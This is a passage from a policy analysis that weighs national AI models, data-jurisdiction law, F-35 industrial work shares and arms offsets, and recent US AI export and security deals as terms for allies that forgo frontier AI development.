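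One reason for a national model is language, since a model may reason well in English and make mistakes on the same problem in Estonian. Culture and law are another, because a model's answers depend on what it has learned and whose values it follows. A model could write perfect Korean and still give an American view of Korean history. The third reason is control of data, since a foreign court could order a provider to hand over what people type in. A hospital might object to this risk to its patients' notes even if it were happy with every answer.

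More American troops would not help with any of these problems. Money would help only if the ally could spend it on a model or computers of its own.

### The gap between English and other languages

The team that built Apertus, a Swiss national model released in September 2025, measured the gap in its own model and several foreign ones (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025, *Apertus*). The team used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in English on academic subjects, and Global-MMLU, which covers the same material in dozens of languages. It also wrote SwitzerlandQA, a test of Swiss regional knowledge in English and the four national languages, German, French, Italian and Romansh. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

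| Model | MMLU (English) | Global-MMLU | Gap in points | SwitzerlandQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 87.5 | 77.8 | 9.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 86.6 | 77.7 | 8.9 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 83.6 | 75.3 | 8.3 | 71.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 62.7 | 6.9 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 79.1 | 64.0 | 15.1 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 72.4 | 57.1 | 15.3 | 60.0 |
| Apertus 8B | 60.9 | 55.7 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

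The larger foreign models lose 8 to 10 points outside English and the small ones lose about 15. Size seems to matter more than age, since the small versions of Llama 3.1 (2024) and Qwen3 (2025) have almost the same gap. Today's frontier models are much stronger than those in the table, so their gap is probably narrower, at least in languages with plenty of written text, such as German, Japanese and Korean. In languages with little text, the gap is likely to be larger than the averages.

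Apertus has the smallest gap in the table between English and multilingual scores, and about 40% of its training text is in languages other than English. But its scores are much lower. Llama 3.3 does better on the multilingual questions than Apertus does on the English ones, and it also beats Apertus on questions about Switzerland. Apertus leads on the Swiss questions only among the three small models.

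For a widely spoken language, then, the quickest way to get better AI is to use a better general model, whoever made it. An ally that gave up access to frontier models would have worse AI in its own language, and a national model like Apertus would make up for little of the loss.

### What the CLOUD Act reaches

Much of the European worry about data concerns the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018. The act settled a dispute between the Justice Department and Microsoft over emails stored on a server in Ireland. It requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction that receives a valid order to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

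Under the US CLOUD Act, investigators need a warrant or another legal order to obtain data held on foreign servers, and the provider can challenge it. The act gives providers an explicit right to object that an order conflicts with foreign law only if the country concerned has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do.

Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation recognises a foreign court's demand for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. In 2019 the EU's data protection authorities advised the European Parliament that an order under the CLOUD Act would not normally be enough by itself to make a transfer lawful. A company that operates on both sides of the Atlantic can therefore face an American order to hand over data and a European rule against doing so.

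In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the head of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. American cloud companies have tried to reassure European customers by using local data centres and staff, but an American parent company may still have "control" of the data under the US CLOUD Act.

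Whether the CLOUD Act applies to data used with an AI model depends on who holds the data, not on who trained the model. A French hospital that downloads Llama and runs it on its own machines sends Meta nothing that an American court could demand. If the same hospital used a French model on an American company's cloud, the court might be able to demand its records. Control of data therefore requires local computers and a model that the user can download, and for that purpose a Swiss, American or Chinese open model would do.

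### Apertus

Switzerland is neutral and has no American security guarantee, so its programme suggests what a country wants from a national model when no alliance is at stake. Its two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built its model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained the larger version on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips of a public supercomputer called Alps. They estimate that the main run took about 6 million chip-hours, 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, excluding failed starts and downtime. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $12 million to $18 million, roughly a fortieth to a thirtieth of Abecassis and colleagues' figure for the most expensive run of 2025. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments.

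Apertus is also far more open than most models called open. Besides the parameters, the Swiss team published the training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts for rebuilding the training data, so outsiders can check what data the model was trained on.

That openness supports the legal side of the project. The team left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling, and applied opt-outs recorded in January 2025 to older copies of the same sites. It used a training method that makes the model less able to repeat texts word for word. For controversial questions, it trained the model to follow a charter based on Swiss constitutional values.

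A government could write such a charter for a foreign open model and train the model further to follow it, but it could not remove the copyrighted books or private details from the original training data. The need for clean training data is therefore one of the better arguments for training a national model from scratch.

The results are modest. Apertus is weak at mathematics and programming, and some early users called it "unusable", according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can process images and handle texts four times as long as the previous version could. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in the CSCS release (2026) that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models".

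### South Korea's competition

South Korea does have an American security guarantee, and it aimed higher. In June 2025 its science ministry started a competition to build Korean models that perform at least 95% as well as the world's leading systems. The ministry lends the teams state-owned chips and eliminates them in rounds. It began with five teams and plans to name two winners in February 2027.

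The first dispute was over what counts as a Korean model. In January 2026 the ministry removed Naver Cloud, an early favourite, because it had adapted existing foreign models and the rules required training from scratch (The Korea Herald, *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*). Naver Cloud, the other eliminated team and Kakao, which had lost earlier, all said they would not apply for the vacant place (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). The startup Motif Technologies eventually took it.

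In August the ministry eliminated Motif too, even though its model scored highest on the main benchmark. Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. According to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert opinions for 35 and user tests for 25. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the scoring, and asked whether the users had known whose model they were testing. The ministry replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria, which favoured practical use.

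Motif's elimination also undermined the ministry's best evidence of progress. According to 이's report on the August results, *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*, the best Korean model trailed the world's best by 19 points on the index in January (32 against 51) and by 16 in August (47 against 63). But the 47 was Motif's, and the best remaining team scored 37, which is 26 points behind the leader and about 59% of its score. Index scores are an imprecise measure of ability, but that is still far below 95%.

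By autumn, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung was saying that the gap had widened since Anthropic presented Claude Mythos in April. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reports that the ministry would keep the competition, with more emphasis on industrial use, and start a separate programme for frontier models. That programme is to begin in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state money. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, lists the main items as 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. Companies have to match the state's investment.

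Even with the matching funds, the sum is less than 2% of the $500 billion that Leicht estimated for a joint allied model. The ministry names the leading Chinese open models as its rivals, so the programme seems to be aiming slightly below the frontier, despite having "frontier" in its name.

Singapore has taken a cheaper route. Its SEA-LION project adapts existing models, including Apertus, to several Southeast Asian languages. Naver was expelled in Korea for doing something similar. Adapting a good foreign model makes sense if the aim is better service in Thai or Tamil, because the model already has abilities that somebody else paid to develop. The Korean rule makes sense if the aim is to have engineers who can build a model without foreign help, which is more a matter of industrial policy and independence than of language.

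### Whether people use a weak national model

A model that few people use does little for a country's language or culture. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects that once a frontier-level Korean model exists, Korean companies and public bodies will prefer it to the winners of the sovereign model competition. He also doubts that the competition is still needed. His reasoning applies even more to the American models that Koreans can already buy.

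The figures for Apertus give him some support. People have downloaded it more than four million times, but its community lead knows of only about 70 outside organisations that use it, though he may not know of them all, and more than a hundred adapted versions. Low use also makes a model harder to improve, because developers learn from users' complaints. In September 2026 the Apertus team arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an AI assistant by the Swiss company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

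Korean companies can get around the problem by putting their models into services people already visit. Upstage owns the web portal Daum and is adding its model there, while another portal, Zum, uses LG's model to summarise news, according to Herald Business' *Korea's national AI race enters decisive month as second evaluation looms*. Visitors to these sites do not choose the model, and many will not notice it.

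Control of data can justify a national model with far fewer users than language and culture can. The Swiss canton of Ticino is moving the translation of its administrative documents to an adapted version of the small Apertus model, which it runs in-house. The office that gains most handles migrants' personal papers in many languages, and Apertus is worth having for that office even if nobody elsewhere in Switzerland uses it. Artificialy, the local company that built the system, says it often prefers Apertus for translation between the national languages and for sensitive documents. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since translating a residence permit does not require a frontier model and sending it abroad could be a serious breach of privacy.

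Low use weakens the cultural argument for a national model the most. If Swiss teenagers ask ChatGPT about politics, the values in the Apertus charter do not affect the answers they read. A government could require schools and ministries to use the national model, but they would then have a worse tool for everything else.

### What a pact on frontier AI could leave alone

A pact that takes away national models adds another cost for the ally. Let *n* be the value it places on what those models do for its language, culture and data. The condition for accepting the bargain becomes

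*g* + *b* − *h* ≥ *s* + *y* + *n*.

If the ally promises only not to train frontier models, *n* should be close to zero. California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Swiss project, Apertus, used about a fifteenth of that for its training run. Under a cap at that level, the project could continue as planned, and its models would keep improving as training methods did.

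Some allies already combine a modest national model with foreign frontier models. Japan, for example, relies on American companies for its most capable AI and invests in Japanese-language models for government services, according to Chatham House. A promise not to train frontier models would hardly affect this arrangement.

Stricter pacts would complicate the case for a national model such as Switzerland's Apertus. Apertus needed thousands of chips, far more than the MIRI draft would allow outside a monitored facility. The Swiss could presumably still train a smaller model under supervision, but foreign inspectors would then be watching a project meant to give the country control. If the pact also cut off access to foreign models, the national model would become much more useful, as it might be the best one left.

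South Korea's frontier programme would conflict with even the mildest pact if it reached the frontier. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon says the country needs the programme to deal with cybersecurity threats and with problems that humanity has not been able to solve. These are reasons of security and scientific gain, which *s* and *y* already include. He says the competition has a different purpose, to spread AI through industry and the public sector. In the Korean case, then, the wish for a frontier model comes from the motives that protection and money are supposed to satisfy, and language and culture add little to it.

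A protector might still object to smaller national models, as Washington objected to South Korea reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, because the engineers and chips used to train them could later train larger ones. An ally that wants to keep its national model would therefore benefit from a pact that specifies how much computing it may use and sets a date for revising that limit.

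## Paying allies with industrial work in the F-35 programme and arms offsets

If a promise of defence does not make up for what an ally loses by forgoing frontier AI, the protector has to add something of economic value. The closest military precedent is the arms trade, where governments that buy foreign weapons usually demand work for their own companies in return. Eight American allies even helped pay to develop the F-35 fighter, partly because they hoped their companies would build some of it.

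### How offsets work

An offset is work, technology or investment that an arms seller gives the buying country as part of the sale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects figures on offsets from arms companies and reports them to Congress. According to BIS's *Offsets in Defense Trade*, virtually all of America's defence trading partners require offsets as a condition of buying, to protect jobs, acquire technology or ease the burden of a large purchase.

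BIS (2011) defines direct offsets as those related to the weapon being sold. For example, the buyer's companies might make parts for an aircraft, assemble it under licence or learn to maintain it. Indirect offsets are unrelated to the weapon, like the doctoral places in Britain that Malaysia negotiated when it bought British arms. BIS reports that 48% of American companies' offset transactions in 2008 were direct and 52% were indirect.

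From 1993 to 2008, American companies signed $97 billion of contracts that came with offsets, and promised offsets worth 71% of that sum. The share was 40% in 2012, 60% in 2014 and 39% in 2015, according to the BIS reports on those years. It also varies widely by buyer. In the mid-1990s, European governments got offsets worth 88% of the contract value on average, while other buyers got 29%, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (1999). BIS's *Sixth Study* mentions deals with offsets above 300%.

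Offset percentages do not measure what the buyer gains. Governments often apply multipliers, so $10 million spent on a favoured university might count as $50 million of offsets. They may also give a company credit for work it did in the country years earlier.

### Who pays for the work

The US government's official policy, quoted in a BIS report, is that offsets are "economically inefficient and trade distorting" and that government agencies may not help companies fulfil them. The company therefore bears the cost, which it can recover by charging more for the weapon.

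The economists Brauer and Dunne (2005) reviewed the evidence and found almost no case in which offsets had clearly helped a country's economic development. Deals with offsets generally cost more than buying the same weapons off the shelf. They created few lasting jobs and, with very few exceptions, transferred little technology, even to the buyer's own arms industry. Brauer and Dunne reached the same conclusion in a later review, *Arms Trade Offsets*.

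A large offset can leave a country worse off. Suppose an air force can buy jets for $10 billion, or for $11 billion with $6 billion of work for local companies. Most of the $6 billion pays for labour and materials that the country could have used for something else. If the real gain is a tenth of that $6 billion, the country has paid an extra $1 billion for a gain of $0.6 billion.

Offsets make more sense for a country with idle workers. They can also be a discount in kind, if the seller faces so little competition that it would have charged $11 billion without them. And they help a defence minister get a purchase through parliament, because voters notice a new factory more than a lower price.

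In the bargain over AI, the economic benefit *b* should therefore count only what the ally gains beyond what it pays. If the protector's companies gave the ally contracts and then raised the price of their models to recover the cost, *b* would stay close to zero even if the contracts were large.

### What the F-35 partners paid and received

The F-35 began as the Joint Strike Fighter. *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the terms on which Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Canada joined the aircraft's development. Each government became a partner at one of three levels, depending on how much it paid. Britain, the only Level I partner, got ten posts in the programme office and a say in the aircraft's requirements. The five Level III partners got one post each and no direct vote on requirements.

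Earlier joint programmes gave each country contracts in proportion to its contribution. GAO found that such fixed shares raised manufacturing costs when European countries helped to build the F-16, and contributed to delays in a joint air-defence system. The F-35 partners had no guaranteed share, so their companies had to compete with American ones for subcontracts, on a principle the Pentagon called "best value".

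The table gives some of the partners' payments and the number of jets that, as of 2003, they expected to buy. The last column divides the payment by the number of jets.

| Country | Paid into development | Jets it expected to buy | Payment per jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $2,056 million | 150 | $13.7 million |
| Netherlands | $800 million | 85 | $9.4 million |
| Turkey | $175 million | 100 | $1.8 million |
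| Canada | $100 million | 60 | $1.7 million |
| All eight partners | $4,535 million | 722 | $6.3 million |
| United States | $28,565 million | 2,443 | $11.7 million |

The smaller partners got a bargain, paying about a seventh as much per jet as the United States. Trimble reported on the aviation site FlightGlobal that Washington would also waive a research charge of $5 million to $7 million on every jet a partner bought. When the estimated development cost rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion, the partners did not have to pay any of the increase. They could also expect a share of the levies on jets sold to other countries. An ordinary offset costs the protector's government nothing, but in this programme American taxpayers covered part of their allies' costs.

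The partners cared most about contracts. Trimble cites a forecast by the firm First Equity that Canadian companies would win work worth $3.9 billion, around forty times what Canada had paid in, and that Britain's return would be more than twenty times its payment. The Canadian forecast assumed that development contracts would continue into production. These totals measure sales, not profit, and not all the jobs the work supports are new, since a machinist who makes F-35 parts might otherwise have made airliner parts. GAO noted in 2003 that the programme office had not evaluated whether its competitive approach was getting competitive results.

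Other partners did badly at first, and Denmark and Norway complained that they were winning too little work, according to Lewis, also in FlightGlobal. This was a serious problem for the Pentagon because most partners could withdraw from the development phase if they were dissatisfied with their industrial participation. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, had already signed side agreements with some governments about the work their companies could bid for, and had promised at least one foreign contractor a set amount of work. Pentagon officials supported the agreements but said they did not know the specific terms. Lockheed then began to reserve some components for partners that could not win work in open competition, as La Franchi reported. The rule against guaranteed shares thus weakened quite early, because the allies' governments needed to show their parliaments some benefit.

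American export controls also limited the contracts that allied firms could win. The programme office and Lockheed told GAO that the development phase could need more than 1,000 export authorisations. One partner country told GAO that some American firms avoided foreign suppliers because of the paperwork, and that some of its own companies could not get a licence in time to bid.

### Whether the F-35 replaced national fighters

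Most F-35 partners had no fighter of their own to give up when they joined, so the programme is not a close parallel to forgoing frontier AI. Canada cancelled its last national fighter, the Avro Arrow, in 1959, and Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway were already flying American F-16s. Britain cancelled the Future Offensive Air System, a planned successor to its Tornado bomber, in 2005. The F-35 may have made that decision easier, but Britain was also buying the Eurofighter Typhoon, which it had developed with Germany, Italy and Spain. Britain and Italy have since started developing another fighter with Japan, and Turkey is developing one called KAAN.

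The F-35 partners had not promised to stop designing fighters, and the countries most able to design them continued to do so. The programme probably made some national projects less attractive by offering a good aircraft at a shared cost, but it is only weak evidence that work shares can persuade a country to abandon an existing project.

### Turkey's removal

Turkey joined the development phase in 2002 and planned to buy 100 jets. Its companies eventually did an estimated 6 to 7% of the programme's industrial work and made more than 900 components, according to *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026). They built centre fuselages, cockpit displays, landing gear and engine parts.

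In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy Russia's S-400 air-defence system for about $2.5 billion. The Pentagon argued that running the system alongside the F-35 could help Moscow gather intelligence on the aircraft. The first S-400 shipment reached Turkey on 12 July 2019, and five days later Washington announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme, as Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia* recounts. Six jets that Lockheed had built for Turkey are still in storage in the United States. Turkey lost its planned fleet and billions of dollars of expected work, even though it remained in NATO and kept the alliance's promise of defence.

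Turkey's industrial work took longer to withdraw than the aircraft, because the Pentagon had to find and approve other suppliers. It took until 2022 to largely phase out the Turkish contracts. By comparison, Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to its best models within hours in June 2026. An ally that makes parts its protector cannot quickly replace has some defence against hold-up, though Turkey's lasted only about three years.

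Turkey may now return to the F-35 programme. President Trump said in July 2026 that he would lift the sanctions imposed on Turkey in 2020 (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). On 1 December he said that Turkey had agreed to get rid of its S-400s and that the United States would supply the jets. The State Department told Newdick's publication that its position had not changed and that American law bars the sale while Turkey has the system. No country has publicly agreed to take the S-400s, and Russia says that any transfer needs its approval. Turkey wants its 100 jets on the original terms (UNN, *Turkey is ready to get rid of Russian S-400s*). Turkey may find it harder to recover the factory work than the aircraft, because other companies now make the parts.

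### Canada's review of its order

Canada announced in January 2023 that it would buy 88 F-35s for about C$19 billion. The cost has since risen to C$27.7 billion, and infrastructure and weapons will add at least C$5.5 billion, according to El Español's *Canadá recibe sus primeros F-35 de Lockheed Martin* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney put the order under review in March 2025, after Trump threatened Canada with tariffs and annexation. That year Trump also talked about giving allies jets with reduced capabilities. Former Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy has warned that Washington controls the aircraft's software, according to CityNews' *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S* (2026).

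Canada received its first two F-35s in October 2026, but they will stay in Arizona for training. Defence Minister David McGuinty then said the review of the purchase would continue for as long as necessary and would weigh industrial benefits, according to CityNews' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026). Báo Mới's *Canada cân nhắc thay 72 chiếc F-35A bằng tiêm kích Thụy Điển* reported in late November that the government had committed to 16 jets and paid for some parts for another 14, but had not decided on the rest.

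Saab of Sweden has offered to build or assemble some of its Gripen fighters in Canada if Ottawa orders at least 40, and has signed up Canadian companies including CAE, IMP and Magellan Aerospace. According to industry sources in *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens* (Charron, 2026), Ottawa might buy both aircraft and end up with more than 88 fighters. Two fleets would need separate training, spare parts and maintenance, and the head of the air force has publicly backed the F-35. Buying the Gripen would still leave Canada subject to American control, because the aircraft's American-designed engine falls under US export law.

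Canada is a partner in the F-35 programme but still reconsidered its order. Its share of the industrial work has not resolved its doubts about trusting the United States. It can threaten to buy elsewhere only because Saab wants to sell it fighters, and a middle power bargaining over frontier AI has fewer rival suppliers to choose from.

### Why a fighter is easier to share than a frontier model

A fighter consists of thousands of parts, and a Dutch or Turkish firm can make one without knowing how to build the others. Training a frontier model is much harder to divide. A single company usually does it, on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and the result is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. *Trends and Challenges in Aerospace Offsets* (1999) notes that economies of scale in design and research dominate the costs of high-technology weapons, much as training costs favour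 large AI developers. But an aircraft maker still has to build every jet after finishing the design, and it can give some of that repeated work to firms in allied countries.

Building fighters is also a small part of an economy. GAO put the cost of buying the whole planned F-35 fleet at $200 billion. If a partner with a GDP of $1 trillion won 5% of that spending over twenty years, it would earn $0.5 billion a year in sales, or 0.05% of GDP. If the same country gave up access to frontier AI and its annual growth were half a percentage point lower as a result, it would lose about $5 billion in the first year and about $50 billion in the tenth. Even if every dollar of sales were pure gain, the F-35 work would cover about a tenth of the loss in the first year and a hundredth in the tenth.

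A government can also estimate roughly what it loses by not building a fighter. It knows how many engineers it would employ and how many jets its neighbours might buy, and can compare that with the contracts on offer. For AI, estimates of lost growth vary too widely to make this comparison. A fixed quantity of work that looked generous at signing could be trivial ten years later. The levies on F-35 exports address this problem on a small scale, because the partners' income rises with sales.

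These objections apply mainly to an ally that gives up access. An ally that promises only not to train frontier models loses less, and a modest work share might make up for that loss, just as a small payment and a chance to bid were enough for countries that had no fighter of their own to abandon.

### What an AI work share would consist of

Training a model is hard to divide, but much of the work around it is not. The table lists the kinds of work a protector could offer and the main drawback of each.

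| Work | What the ally would gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines, memory and other hardware | Sales and skills that are hard to move | The Netherlands and South Korea already have much of this work |
| Data centres, which Gulf states have sought | Construction jobs, tax revenue and computers on its territory | Few permanent jobs, and heavy use of electricity |
| Preparing data and checking models' answers | Jobs that can start quickly | Easy to move abroad or automate |
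| Safety testing | Expertise and an early view of new models | Few posts, and the protector can stop it |
| Adapting models for local industry | Many jobs and experience in using AI | Local companies would do much of it anyway |
| Research posts in the protector's laboratories | Knowledge of how to build frontier models | This is what the pact is supposed to prevent |

Research posts have the most awkward drawback. Buyers of weapons often value technology transfer above ordinary contracts because it teaches their engineers to do more for themselves. But if an ally has promised not to train frontier models, the protector will want to withhold that kind of knowledge. The F-35 programme had a milder version of this problem. GAO warned that sharing the aircraft with partners would test the limits of what American policy allowed allies to see, and the programme sometimes asked for exceptions.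 An AI pact could hardly grant many exceptions without defeating its purpose.

That would leave the ally with work at the edges of the industry. Almost all F-35 partners had a similar complaint about the quality of the work open to foreign companies. Data preparation jobs would be a poor exchange for a place in the industry, and the models themselves may soon do that work.

The protector could also offer work that the ally would have had anyway. If an American company counted its usual purchases of Korean memory chips towards a work share, South Korea would gain nothing, just as a weapons buyer gains nothing when it credits a company for an old investment. An agreement would need to record what the company already buys and count only the increase.

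An AI work share would also be harder to keep than one in a fighter. An air force flies the same aircraft for decades and keeps needing parts, but a developer replaces its models within a year or so. Data work tied to one model would come up for renewal with each new model, when the ally had already given its promise and had less to bargain with. Hardware work is safer, because a factory takes years to build and the next model will need chips too. The ally would do best to ask for new plants that make parts the protector would take years to source elsewhere, just as the Pentagon took years to replace Turkey's F-35 parts.

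## Deals since 2025 that combine protection with AI chips and exports

Since 2025 the United States has offered AI chips, data centres and models to friendly governments that it also arms or protects, much as it gave F-35 partners factory work along with their aircraft. The closest examples of deals that combine AI with protection are in the Gulf, with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, none of which has a defence treaty with Washington. Two wider schemes, the American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica, offer many countries AI and cooperation on supply chains but no military protection.

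### The United Arab Emirates

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a joint AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The National. Its planned capacity was five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Leicht estimates that three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would draw five to six gigawatts, so the finished campus could hold nearly as much hardware as the joint frontier project he estimated would cost $500 billion. The Emirati company G42 was to build the campus, and the Commerce Department said that American companies would run the data centres.

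The Emirates offered a lot in return. In March 2025 they had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is about a quarter of their GDP each year, so the total probably includes investments that Emirati funds would have made anyway. In May they also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. They agreed to bring their security rules closer to America's and to stop American technology from reaching third countries.

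Washington controls the pace through chip licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. At Leicht's ratio of chips to power, that would fill a little over 1% of the campus. Filling the rest requires further licences for G42 or the American operators, and a licence permits a sale but doesn't guarantee it. The governments have also set up a joint working group on AI, which first met in April 2026.

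Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the Emirates were in no position to ask for much more, because persuading Washington to allow the chip exports at all was already contentious. He knows of no deal so far that guarantees a host country the same access to frontier models as the American market. The Emirates therefore got permission to buy, at market prices, chips that other countries also wanted. The benefit *b*, as defined earlier, is only how much more these chips earn them, after costs, than the next best hardware they could have bought.

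The United States' military ties with the Emirates are weaker than its commercial ones. In 2024 it named the Emirates a "major defence partner", which brings closer training and procurement but no promise to fight for them. But a large data centre is a fixed target, so hosting one makes protection more valuable. Ship traffic through the Strait of Hormuz stopped for several weeks during the 2026 war with Iran, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In March, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, described a world in which cables and ports "become the battlefield" and said the war made the AI partnership with the Emirates more meaningful.

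American servers in Abu Dhabi might also give Washington its own reason to defend the emirate, somewhat as American troops did in West Germany and South Korea. But servers are a weaker commitment than troops, because a company can move its customers' work to another data centre and claim on its insurance.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

When Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House on 18 November 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement and a separate memorandum on an AI partnership. Trump also named the kingdom a major non-NATO ally, and the Saudis raised their promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The Commerce Department then licensed Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy as many chips as the UAE's G42, on the same conditions.

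The protection in this package is weaker than the titles suggest. A major non-NATO ally can buy surplus American equipment and join some military research, but the status carries no guarantee of defence, and a president can end it after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The Senate did not ratify the defence agreement as a treaty, and the White House's summary of it dealt mainly with making it easier for American arms companies to work in the kingdom and with Saudi payments towards American military costs.

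The White House presented the Saudi agreements together, though each stands on its own. Saudi Arabia had a rare chance to improve its defence ties and asked for AI chips at the same time, so it evidently did not see one as a substitute for the other. But it is an oil exporter looking for new industries, so it may want data centres more than most governments do.

Qatar received the firmest promise. In an executive order of 1 October 2025, three weeks after an Israeli air strike on Doha, Trump declared that the United States would regard any armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security, and would respond by military means if necessary. He cited Qatar's record of hosting American forces and acting as a mediator. The order does not mention AI. Qatar joined Pax Silica the following January as its eighth signatory, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), but the close timing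 is poor evidence of a trade, so the case is better read as protection without an AI bargain. The promise is also easy to undo, since any president can revoke an executive order.

### The American AI Exports Program

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to promote exports of American AI. The program aims to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department has since renamed it the American SI Exports Program, using the White House's preferred term, "SI".

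The main product of the American AI Exports Program is the full-stack export package, a five-layer bundle that a foreign government or company can buy as a whole. In *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration invited groups of companies to assemble these packages. American officials then show the packages to foreign buyers as a standing offer.

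1. Hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, networking equipment and cloud services.
2. Data pipelines, which prepare the information that a model uses.
3. AI models.
4. Security, including protection against cyberattacks.
5. Applications for particular sectors, such as health or farming.

The American AI Exports Program favours American suppliers, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by the Berlin think tank GPPi. At least 51% of the hardware's value should come from the United States, and the models should come from companies that Americans own and control. A package may not include companies from countries of concern, mainly China, or open-weight models made there, which excludes DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

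Companies from friendly countries can join a consortium, and Nokia, SAP and Siemens were among the European firms that showed interest. Foreign companies can lead on hardware or models only in exceptional cases. The Commerce Department may exempt a "national champion enterprise", but only in its home country. The French company Mistral could supply the model for a package sold in France if American companies supplied the other main layers.

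That exemption is worth much less than a share of F-35 production. Turkish factories made parts for the whole international fleet, whereas Mistral's exemption would cover customers it can already reach without Washington's help. Foreign firms have a better opportunity in the 49% of hardware value that need not be American, but nobody guarantees them any of it.

### Financing and the February 2026 additions

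At an AI summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, announced several additions. Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* lists a national champions initiative to connect partner countries' leading AI companies with the American technology. It also lists new financing through the World Bank, the US Export-Import Bank and America's development finance agency, and a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help buyers use AI in public services. (Some reports use "national champions" for the American companies instead, as does Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*.)

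Most of the money is credit. Designated packages get a referral to federal lenders, government help in winning contracts and a faster review of export licences, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The buyer has to repay what it borrows, so only the saving on interest counts towards *b*. If a country borrowed $1 billion at two percentage points below the rate it would otherwise pay, it would gain $20 million in the first year, and less as it repaid the loan.

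By July 2026 the Commerce Department had 78 applications, and on 16 November it named the first 33 consortia. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* counts 19 lead companies among them, since several lead more than one. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports Salesforce's selection and the promise of priority in export reviews. Selection does not bring a contract, so by late November the programme had produced offers but no announced sales. On 30 November the department was due to open a second route, for groups that form around one foreign deal and supply only the layers it needs. A government that wants American chips but its own models should find that route more attractive.

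The Commerce Department was tightening export controls at the same time. According to ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that might supply large amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries. It also extends licensing for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Singapore had signed a declaration on AI supply chains with the United States the day before news of the rule appeared. Brazil and Indonesia are two of the three markets that GPPi named in August as likely targets of the export programme. Priority in licensing is worth more to buyers in those countries now that they need licences.

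### Pax Silica and its three declarations

Pax Silica, the State Department's initiative on AI supply chains, covers the chain from minerals and energy to chips and models. Governments have signed three separate texts under it, which are easy to confuse.

| Text | Date | Signatories | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | To cooperate on supply chains, investment screening and the protection of technology |
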